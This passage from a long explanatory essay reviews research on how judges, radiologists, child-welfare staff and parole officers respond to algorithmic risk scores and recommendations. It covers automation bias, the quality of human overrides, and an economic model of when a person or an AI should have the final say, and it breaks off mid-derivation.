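If an agency builds a tool on a vendor's language model, the vendor can also change how the tool behaves. Suppose the vendor replaces the model behind a program that summarises asylum interviews. The new version might leave out different details, although nobody at the agency decided that it should. The error rate the Home Office found in its trial might not hold for the new model. An agency could keep more control by contracting for a fixed version and repeating its tests before moving to another, but it would still have to move if the vendor withdrew the old one.

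When an agency retires a system, it chooses what information its staff will still be able to find. On 26 September 2025 the Social Security Administration closed a website that its staff had used every day to look up pending appeals. It told them where to find the information that had moved, and gave them a temporary workaround for tracking cases in which a judge had reversed a decision on Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for people with little money. If the workaround missed a case, a claimant who had won an appeal might have to telephone the office to find out why no payment had arrived.

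## How a recommendation changes what a person decides

Suppose a judge plans to require bail, then sees the recommendation "release" and lets the defendant go without bail. The recommendation may have given her information, convincing her that the defendant was less risky than she thought. It may have changed her incentives, because if he commits a crime, people will blame her less for having followed official advice. Or it may have reduced her attention, so that she never read the page about his last arrest.

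A judge may follow a recommendation because it informs her, because following it protects her from blame, or because she no longer reads the files. These reasons are hard to tell apart because the decision looks the same in each case, but the difference matters when the recommendations are often wrong. A judge who uses them as information should stop following them once she learns this. One who follows them to avoid blame has a reason to continue, and one who no longer reads the files may never find out.

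### The same prediction with a new recommendation

Agencies often introduce a score and a recommendation together, or change both at once, as ICE did in 2017, so researchers can't tell which one affected decisions. Kentucky already had a score when it introduced a recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this as a natural experiment, in which a policy change creates the comparison a researcher would otherwise have to arrange. The study covers about 131,000 initial bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013.

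A pretrial officer gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points and telephoned a judge, who decided on bail within a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), but didn't give the number. The scoring method stayed the same, but from 8 June 2011 a new law recommended that judges require no money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

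The law's recommendations were much more lenient than judges' existing practice. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing defendants without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a lenient recommendation designed to match existing practice would have covered scores below 4, whereas the legislature's covered scores below 14.

Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, which had no recommendation before or after the law. Lenient decisions in the low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk cases, from a base of 31%, an increase of about half. But the defendants in the two groups were very different, so Albright also looked at those close to the cut-off. Scores of 13 and 14 represent almost the same risk, but only a score of 13 came with a recommendation.

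After the law took effect, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get a lenient decision than those just above it. The recommendation was only part of the reason, because judges also heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and more of the high-risk group had felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points, or about 40% of the 16% rate among defendants with a score of 14.

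The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points may come from judges who were hearing the label for the first time. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the label by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 points afterwards. If the label had the same effect on every judge who heard it, judges were using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9).

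Let *R* be the effect of the recommendation and *L* the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", both in percentage points. The law brought the label into the remaining 20% of cases, so:

6.2 = *R* + 0.2*L*

The old gap of 6.5 points was 0.8*L* plus the effect of the felony convictions. If convictions can only make judges stricter, *L* is at most 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points. *R* must then be between 4.6 and 6.2 points. The recommendation therefore increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. McKay (2025) gives 50% in *Who decides?*, an article based on an earlier draft.

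The range from 30% to 40% allows for the unknown effect of the label but not for statistical error. The estimates for the period before the law are noisy because they use less than three months of data. Albright therefore ran a separate check on people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could see that these defendants were low risk with little help from a label. The recommendation still raised the share of lenient decisions in this group by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

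### Sharing the blame

Albright argues that the recommendation changed the consequences of a mistake. If it had only given judges information, those who already knew the risk level would have decided as before.

In Albright's model, if a judge requires no money, there is a probability *p* that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again, which would harm the judge's reputation by *C*. If she requires money, there is a probability *q* that the defendant will stay in jail, which would harm the judge by *J*. She requires money when *pC* is greater than *qJ*. The model assumes that she suffers no harm if a defendant raises the money and then commits a crime, because her strictness will look justified.

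Suppose *p* is 0.2, *C* is 10, *q* is 0.5 and *J* is 2. The expected cost is 2 for leniency and 1 for money bail, so the judge requires money. If a recommendation lets her share the blame with the legislature and *C* falls to 4, the expected cost of leniency drops to 0.8 and she chooses it, even though she still thinks the risk is 20%.

A judge's mistakes are also easier to see when she is lenient because, as McKay points out, nobody can observe whether a defendant held on bail would have come to court. Advice to release therefore protects judges when they are most exposed to blame. McKay quotes Albright as saying that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Advice against release can expose judges to more blame if they release the defendant anyway. After a man released on low bail in Milwaukee committed a lethal crime, critics of the district attorney complained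 that the bail did not match the risk assessment.

Albright reached this explanation by elimination and did not measure judges' fear of blame. The recommendation came from a statute, so some judges may have thought they ought to respect the legislature's view. Others may have disliked having to give a reason for departing from the recommendation. A judge who didn't know how often "moderate" defendants got into trouble might also have inferred from it that this was not very often, though that is much less plausible for first-time misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors. Albright's abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website uses a broader phrase, "changing the cost of certain decisions", which fits the evidence better than liability alone.

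### Detention advice before an election

Elections change a judge's incentives but not the information a score gives about a defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. It compares 17 judges who were up for reelection in 2017 with 38 who were not, using 38,953 cases from November 2016 to July 2019.

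The algorithm recommended pretrial detention in 20% of cases, but judges released 67% of those defendants, according to the online appendix by Angelova and colleagues. Just before an election, the judges who were running became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so following the advice more often did not noticeably protect the public.

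This fits the idea that judges fear blame for ignoring a warning, but elections could also make them harsher for other reasons. A judge who wanted to look tough, for example, would detain more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm. The Kentucky study is better evidence of the recommendation's own effect, because the recommendation changed for some defendants and not for others. The election study shows that the same judge, with the same tool, may give its advice more weight in one month than in the next. An agency that measured its override rate only in an election season would get a misleading result.

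### How radiologists weigh a prediction

Bail judges don't usually state how likely they think a new arrest is, so researchers can't see directly whether a score has changed their beliefs. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to look at chest X-rays and estimate how likely each patient was to have certain conditions. For some cases, the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI model's probabilities, or both. The AI used only the X-ray, so radiologists who saw the history had private information. The X-rays all came from past cases, and mistakes couldn't harm the patients or lead to a lawsuit, so the experiment mainly tests the information channel.

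The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. On average, the radiologists became more accurate when they saw the clinical history, but not when they saw the AI's predictions. Accuracy here means agreement with the pooled judgment of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

The radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions, which made their estimates more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Assistance also helped radiologists who were unsure but made confident ones less accurate. Extra information should not make a perfect reasoner less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's predictions with their own judgement badly.

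Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. One, automation neglect, is giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to one's own. The other, signal dependence neglect, is treating the AI's prediction and one's own reading as independent, although both come partly from the same image.

Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI gives a prediction that is four times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. She should multiply her odds by four, to 12 to 1 (92%), only if the prediction is independent evidence. But the AI has mostly detected the same shadow. Among patients whose X-rays look like this to her, its prediction might be only 1.5 times as common in those with the disease as in those without it, which would make the correct odds 4.5 to 1 (82%). A radiologist who arrived at 92% would have counted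 the shadow twice.

The model that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to the data can be written as:

reported odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b* × (own odds)^*d*

An ideal reasoner has *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and measures the AI's evidence after allowing for the overlap. *b* is smaller than *d* in automation neglect and larger in automation bias. If the radiologist in the example ignores the overlap but has a *b* of 0.5 and a *d* of 1, she multiplies her odds by two instead of four and reports 6 to 1 (86%). Underweighting the AI's evidence partly offsets her failure to allow for the overlap, but she is still too confident.

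Automation neglect alone could not explain why the advice sometimes did harm, because a person who gives useful evidence too little weight still gains something from it. Double counting can leave someone worse off than if they had never seen the prediction, so Agarwal and colleagues would rarely show it to the radiologist who makes the diagnosis. General distrust of the AI doesn't seem to be the main problem, since only 16% of the radiologists thought it was inaccurate.

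*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for "data-generating process"), another experiment on how people update their beliefs, also found automation neglect. Participants received a qualitative recommendation instead of an exact probability. They gave it more weight when they believed the AI was more accurate, but still held on to their own initial assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate than people.

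### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Most research on advice looks at whether people follow it and measures probabilities less closely. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes automation bias, which leads people to follow automated advice too much, and algorithm aversion, which leads them to follow it too little. Complex tasks and time pressure can increase automation bias, and having to justify a decision to others can reduce it. The judges facing reelection, however, followed advice more under scrutiny, perhaps because voters notice a released defendant's crime but rarely examine the reasoning behind a decision to detain.

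Researchers can test for automation bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study that tracked radiologists' eyes as they read breast scans. When the AI wrongly suggested that a scan showed no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at these cases less often and for less time. This is the most direct evidence for the attention channel, although the channels can overlap because a radiologist who believes that a scan is clear has less reason to keep searching it.

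A common safeguard is to have people reach their own view before they see the advice, but this does not always stop them from abandoning a correct answer. In an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers secretly moved 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category on a scale used to classify breast scans. When radiologists saw the altered advice first, they showed automation bias in 36.1% of cases. When they read the scan first, they wrongly changed a correct answer towards the advice in 33.9%. The second figure is stronger evidence that the advice changed decisions, because some radiologists who saw the advice first might have made the same mistake without it.

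The best-known evidence for algorithm aversion comes from experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, which Agarwal and colleagues compare with their own findings. People who had seen a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They seem to have judged the model's errors more harshly than they would have judged a person's.

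People sometimes ignore an algorithm's advice for reasons other than aversion to algorithms. Judges in Pennsylvania disregarded a sentencing tool mostly because they found it unhelpful, according to an interview study described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Campaigners had persuaded the state's sentencing commission to remove the tool's most controversial parts, including the direct display of risk scores. A judge may be sensible to disregard a tool that provides little information.

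People can also follow advice selectively, accepting it when it matches what they already think. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this selective adherence in the Netherlands by giving participants a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence, and telling them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first two experiments, participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm. But in the second, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source.

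This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, the only one with civil servants as participants. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused many families, often from ethnic minorities, of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, that alertness may fade once people stop talking about the scandal.

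*‘Just like I thought’* tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock predictive policing system, varying whether a recommendation agreed with their intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. This selectivity helps when the algorithm is wrong and the officer is right. But it is a serious problem if an agency bought the algorithm to correct officers' prejudices, because officers will tend to reject the recommendations that were supposed to change their minds.

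Explanations reduced both kinds of error in the breast-scan experiment with altered advice, so the evidence on them is mixed. An explanation may help a radiologist check a particular feature of an image, but a police officer at a desk cannot quickly verify a prediction about where a crime will happen.

### Reliance that grows with use

Many experiments last an hour or two, but officials may use the same tool every day for years. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, summarises experiments on how people get used to assistance. Reliance grew more over time with systems that gave direct answers than with systems that supported the user's own deliberation. When a system later gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The essay gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard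 to judge.

The finding matters for language-model assistants because their designers can choose between these formats. An assistant can draft a refusal for a benefits officer to approve, or prompt the officer to identify the document that shows the claimant has savings. The draft will probably save more time in a short trial, but a week-long trial would miss any loss of vigilance that builds up over months.

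Reliance can also grow because people learn that a tool is good. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used AI in ordinary clinical work to look for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Their use of it changed over time in ways consistent with either learning or automation bias. Hospitals could find out which it was by occasionally including old cases that they know the AI got wrong.

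The radiologists also accepted negative results from the AI more readily than positive ones. Convenience may have played a part, because a positive result means more work for a busy doctor. But the AI's negative results may also have been more reliable, which would make the difference reasonable.

People's backgrounds affect how easily advice changes their minds. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and members of the public responded to advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The public switched their answers more often than the cadets in every condition. Both groups switched least when the advice came from a human analyst with low confidence. The cadets responded mainly to signs that the adviser's confidence was justified, such as training, testing and error rates, and less to whether the adviser was human. The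 cadets' own training may be the reason, but the study did not test this, and people who choose a military academy may differ from the public in other ways.

### Influence without the right to decide

Kentucky's legislators did not take the bail calls and had no power to release anyone, but the recommendation they wrote caused about five or six of every 100 defendants just below the cut-off to get a lenient decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains real authority by knowing more than the superior. The legislators, who knew far less about each defendant than the judge did, had real authority because they could change the consequences the judge might face for a decision.

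The recommendation had only partial authority. After the law took effect, judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases in which the recommendation was against it. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* estimates that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by only 4. Release rates would change less than bail decisions in any case, because some defendants pay bail and go home.

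The legislators could also have used the same scores to push judges toward stricter decisions. Albright notes that a cut-off of 2 instead of 14 would have suggested that the state wanted fewer lenient decisions than judges were already making. A defendant with a score of 10 would have had the same predicted risk under either cut-off, but under the lower one, a judge who required no money from him would have had no recommendation to point to if he disappeared.

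## Whether human overrides improve decisions

An override can make a decision better or worse, and the override rate doesn't show which. A judge may release a defendant whom the algorithm recommended detaining because she knows he missed his last hearing while in hospital. The algorithm counted only the missed hearing, so her override makes good use of information it lacked. Another judge may override a recommendation to release because a different defendant committed a murder last week, which is the kind of error the court adopted the algorithm to prevent. The override rate also leaves out officers who change a doubtful answer before the score appears.

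### The outcomes nobody sees

The obvious test is to compare what happened after the judges' decisions with what would have happened if the court had followed the algorithm. Court records supply only part of this comparison. They show whether a defendant released against the algorithm's advice missed court or was arrested again, but when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody can find out how that person would have behaved.

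Evaluating an algorithm using only the defendants whom judges released can make it look safer than it is, because the judges may have had good reasons for detaining the others. Suppose an algorithm would release 80 of 100 defendants, and judges released 70 of those 80. If seven of the 70 got into trouble, the rate is 10%. But if four of the ten whom the judges detained would also have got into trouble, the algorithm's true rate is 11 out of 80, or about 14%.

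Judges also differ in how strict they are. A judge who releases very few people may see little misconduct among them even if he or she is no better at judging risk than a lenient colleague.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) avoided both problems in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The figures below come from the 2023 working paper version, which covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, along with a recommendation to release or detain. They released 83% of defendants. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

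The method relies on how the court assigned cases. Judges worked rotating shifts, so a defendant got whichever judge was on duty. Judges who worked the same kind of shift therefore faced roughly the same mix of defendants, as if the court had assigned cases at random.

At a given cut-off, the algorithm would release all defendants whose scores fall at or below it. If one judge had released all her defendants in this group, her cases would reveal the group's misconduct rate, and the same rate would apply to her colleagues' defendants. Few judges release everybody, so Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate within the group against the misconduct rate among those the judge released, then drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. For example, if judges who release 80% see 12% misconduct and judges who release 90% see 13%, the line reaches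 14% at 100%. In the real data, it reached 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for the 84.5% whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

They repeated this for a range of cut-offs and joined the results into a curve, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate from about 70% to 100%. Each judge's overrides then have an effect of:

Δ = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

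A judge who releases 84.5% of defendants and sees a 17% misconduct rate has a Δ of 3.2 percentage points. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order has a Δ of zero, because her overrides reflect a different preference, not a different prediction. Δ is positive only if the judge releases riskier people than the algorithm would and detains safer ones in their place.

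### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than releasing the same number of people at random.

A lottery would release people of average risk, so its misconduct rate would be 14.7%. The rate among the people the judges released was 15.9%. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the rate, but it would have raised the number of defendants who committed misconduct from about 13 of every 100 (15.9% of the 83 released) to about 15.

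The 69% figure is much less certain than the 90%. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. In the published abstract, Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% and 10% figures but say only that "most" judges made overrides no better than random.

The method also depends on extending the line correctly, since it estimates how people would have behaved if judges had released them. Angelova and colleagues tried several alternatives. In one, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made best- and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The algorithm was fairly simple and added up points for things like age and previous arrests. When they replaced it with a machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

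Other courts may have better judges. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This estimate is a minimum and comes from a different method, so it doesn't contradict the 90% figure, but it is a good reason not to apply that figure to every court.

Earlier evidence against overrides came from hiring. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who often overrode the algorithm's advice ended up with worse employees overall. That comparison covers each manager's whole record, so some individual overrides may have been good decisions.

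### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues could not measure each judge's performance precisely, so they divided the judges into two groups. The stronger group contained every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This threshold is generous, so some of these judges may have been no better than the algorithm. As a group, they still reduced misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, while the weaker group increased misconduct by 3.5 points.

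The stronger judges did not override less often than the others. They were similar in experience, sex, race and political affiliation, and were no more likely to have a law degree. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, which was the only clear difference in background.

The two groups also treated the facts behind the score in much the same way. For example, both were less likely to release people who were already on probation or parole than the score alone would suggest. The difference seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm ignored. Weaker judges were especially reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing than the stronger judges to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat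 to a victim, even though those factors did predict misconduct.

Weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant before them. Their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they heard the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, even though a different judge had usually released that person. Stronger judges' rates barely changed after such cases. Across all the judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. The misconduct rate did not noticeably improve.

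Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Fear of blame could produce the same pattern, and Albright thought it explained how Kentucky judges responded to recommendations. Either way, because the judges were free to override, a defendant's release depended partly on someone else's crime.

The stronger judges set money bail less often and more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey of 28 judges, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to race. Some of the stronger judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from better predictions, since treatment could make a defendant more likely to turn up for court.

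### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Staff at Allegheny County's child-protection hotline have more information than the bail judges. They hear the caller's account and can search the family's records before deciding whether to investigate. The county used the first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool from August 2016 to November 2018. It marked the cases with the highest foster-care scores for mandatory investigation, which only a supervisor could waive.

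For some time, the tool also miscalculated some scores because certain database queries wrongly returned zero, as if part of a family's history did not exist. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* used this fault to examine how staff respond to wrong scores, which no county would deliberately show them about real children. It compares the displayed score with the score the tool should have produced across 11,802 reports.

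Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the children whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. After an investigation, the county provided services in more than half of these underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others, so staff had apparently found families who needed help.

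In an automated system, every wrong score would have taken effect. But the study doesn't show that staff could outperform the tool when it worked properly. "Correct" here means the score the tool should have shown, and staff could look up the same records that the tool had misread. They had also learned to do the job without a score. Recruits who have always worked with a score may be slower to notice when it doesn't fit the file.

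### Racial disparities in the same county

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) originally found that if Allegheny County had let the tool decide by itself, it would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children, and that staff using the tool had reduced the gap to 9 points. The county then sent them corrected data. The table uses the new figures from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

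| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating every high-risk score (15 or more) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only cases marked mandatory | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The usual comparison is between the second and third rows, but those policies investigate different numbers of children. The tool alone would have investigated 58% of all children, well above the staff's rate for either group, so part of the tool's larger gap could come from the cut-off. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. The last row suggests that the cut-off isn't the whole explanation, because even a policy that investigated far fewer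 children than the staff did would have had a larger gap than theirs.

The first two rows show that the gap was almost the same before the county introduced the tool. Staff therefore seem to have done more to keep the tool from widening the disparity than to use it to reduce the disparity in their own decisions.

Whether a smaller gap between groups means better decisions depends on how many children in each group were in danger. The evidence on accuracy is inconclusive. In the original data, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff who used it, but in the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is better.

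They also doubt that accuracy at predicting the tool's target outcome is a fair test, because the tool predicted events over the next two years, while staff were often asking whether a child was safe now. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, describes a worker who searched the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker thought that a prison term from ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today". The prison term may help predict what happens over the next two years and still be no reason to investigate this week's call.

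### A randomised trial with hospital records

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring harm outside the child-protection system. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children in another American county. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of foster care for a random set of families. They did not have to follow the score or even look at it, but they looked at it in at least 73% of decisions.

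Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams seem to have picked better cases to investigate, and the reduction did not come from investigating more families or concentrating on children with high scores. Investigators found an injury in about 11% of the families they visited when the team had the score and 6% when it did not. The investigators did not receive the score as part of their work.

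The teams' notes give a clue about how this happened. When teams had the score, they more often discussed siblings and custody, and used words such as "new" and "prior" that connect the latest allegation to the family's past. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that with the score, the teams didn't have to piece together a long history and had more time to consider what had changed.

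This is strong evidence that a score can help people who are free to disregard it. The evidence that they do better than the score alone is weaker, because legal and practical constraints ruled out having the algorithm decide by itself for one group of families. Grimon and Mills estimated the missing comparison statistically and concluded that staff with the tool would probably prevent more harm and treat groups more equally than the tool alone.

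Grimon and Mills' result is more favourable to people than the average of earlier experiments. In a 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI generally did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person alone did better than the AI. Grimon and Mills think their trial fits this pattern, because the social workers had information that the algorithm lacked and knew what went into the score. The experiments in the meta-analysis used older AI systems, so its average may not apply to current ones, which more often outperform people.

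### Advisers and parole officers

Hospital admissions are an unusually good measure. More often, researchers have to infer from officials' behaviour whether the officials know anything useful. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) does this for college advisers at Georgia State University, who used an early-warning system to find students at risk of failing. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with 520 students and recorded which of 20 kinds of action they took, such as telling a student to correct a timetable or see a careers counsellor.

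If advisers' actions predict which of two students with the same school grades, test scores and family finances will later do better, the advisers may be responding to something that isn't in the data. Schechtman and colleagues found this pattern for five kinds of action, and estimate that two out of three actions the advisers took were plausibly based on information an algorithm would not have had. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and problems at home.

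Expert advisers should pass this test, but passing it doesn't prove expertise, because an adviser who noticed that a student was unhappy and recommended something useless would pass too. With 20 kinds of action and two outcomes to check, a couple of the five links could also be due to chance. Students in the programme graduated at a higher rate than those with ordinary advisers, but they got more intensive advice as well as an early-warning system, so the improvement can't be credited to the advisers' discretion. The system identified students who might need help and the advisers decided what to do, so the advisers weren't overriding it in the strict sense.

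Parole officers in Georgia sometimes override an algorithm that scores each person from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) used the random assignment of officers to study 8,352 people with scores near a cut-off. When officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended, fewer people faced a new arrest within three years. Choosing lighter supervision had no significant effect.

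Assamidanov and Powell take this as a sign that officers notice things the algorithm misses. A simpler explanation for the stricter overrides is that supervision works. If closer supervision prevents crime, officers who assigned it at random would also see fewer arrests. Showing that officers chose well would require comparing their choices with the same amount of extra supervision given to other people. The lenient overrides are more interesting because they saved officers' time without a clear increase in arrests, though a study of this size could miss a small increase.

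### From bad overrides to automation

Angelova and colleagues write that the city they studied could substantially reduce misconduct by automating release decisions. Even if nine judges in ten override badly, that would justify letting the algorithm decide only if misconduct is the right thing to measure, people have little useful private information, and the court can't tell in advance which judges will override well.

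Bail overrides are relatively easy to evaluate because the law in that city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges may care more about violence than about a missed hearing, but 91% of them still did worse than the algorithm when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The same comparison would not work for sentencing, where a judge may also consider punishment or rehabilitation.

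In child protection, even a perfect prediction of risk could rank families in the wrong order for investigation. Suppose one child has a 40% risk of entering foster care, but a caseworker already visits every week, so an investigation would reduce the risk only to 39%. Another child has a 15% risk, which an investigation would reduce to 5%. The second child would benefit ten times as much, despite the lower score. Grimon and Mills think the teams in their study may have been considering this benefit, which would explain how the teams prevented injuries without investigating more high-scoring children. An evaluation based on how often staff agreed with the score would have rated these teams lower for doing so.

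The bail judges also had little chance to learn anything the algorithm did not know. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The study is good evidence about overrides made in those conditions, but a judge with half an hour and a defence lawyer who had called the hospital might do better. She might also overreact to more irrelevant facts. If some of the judges' private information proves reliable, the court could add it to the algorithm, as Angelova and colleagues suggest, but someone would still have to record it accurately.

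In this city, identifying the judges who override well would add only modestly to the gains from automation. The average effects for the two groups of judges imply that the weaker group decided about 78% of cases. Automating every decision would reduce misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Automating only the weaker group's decisions would reduce it by about 2.7 points, roughly 0.3 points more. In an office where half the staff were good at overriding, the benefit of keeping their overrides would be much larger.

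Judges' skill at overriding the algorithm persists over time. A judge whose first batch of cases suggested that she was one point worse than the algorithm was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second. But about 600 cases per judge were too few to measure most judges' skill reliably, and nothing in a judge's background except a history of police work helped to predict it. To find out which new judges override well, a court would have to let all of them override for several years and accept the extra misconduct and needless detention that the bad ones caused in the meantime.

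## Who should have the final say: an economic model

A person who expects a machine to decide may investigate less, and then have little to offer when the machine has no answer. Comparisons of officials with algorithms usually leave this out because they take the officials' effort as given. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) examine when this risk justifies giving a person the final say, even if the AI serves the organisation's interests better.

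The model is based on Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority, but an AI does the superior's investigating, so it takes her no effort.

### Different favourites

Suppose an employment office is choosing a training course for an unemployed person. Several courses look alike at first. The office would prefer the one most likely to lead to a job, while the caseworker would prefer another, whose provider does most of the paperwork. A third course would be bad for everyone because its provider is about to go bankrupt. The office can also offer no course, and both the office and the caseworker would rather do that than pick one blindly.

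The office's preferred option is worth *B* to the office and *βb* to the caseworker. The caseworker's preferred option is worth *b* to her and *αB* to the office. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1. α measures how well the caseworker's preferred option serves the office, and β measures how well the office's serves her. If α is 0.8, the office gets 80% of *B* when the caseworker's preferred option is chosen.

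The AI learns what the courses are worth with probability *E*, and everyone knows *E*. The caseworker learns what they are worth to her with probability *e*, and raising *e* takes effort *g*(*e*) on her part. The office first decides who has the final say, and the caseworker then decides how hard to investigate. The side without the final say reports what it has found, and the other side chooses.

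If the caseworker has the final say, she picks her own favourite when she knows which it is. Otherwise she accepts the AI's recommendation, if there is one. The expected payoffs are:

Office: *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

Caseworker: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eβb* − *g*(*e*)

If the AI has the final say, it picks the office's favourite whenever it can identify it. When it finds nothing, the office accepts the caseworker's proposal:

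Office: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

Caseworker: *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*)

AI authority in this model is therefore a form of selective automation, since the caseworker still settles the cases the AI can't. Full automation would give the office only *EB*.

### How hard the caseworker looks

The caseworker investigates until a little more effort costs her as much as it brings in. Write *h* for her effort when she has the final say and *m* for her effort when the machine has it. Her choices satisfy:

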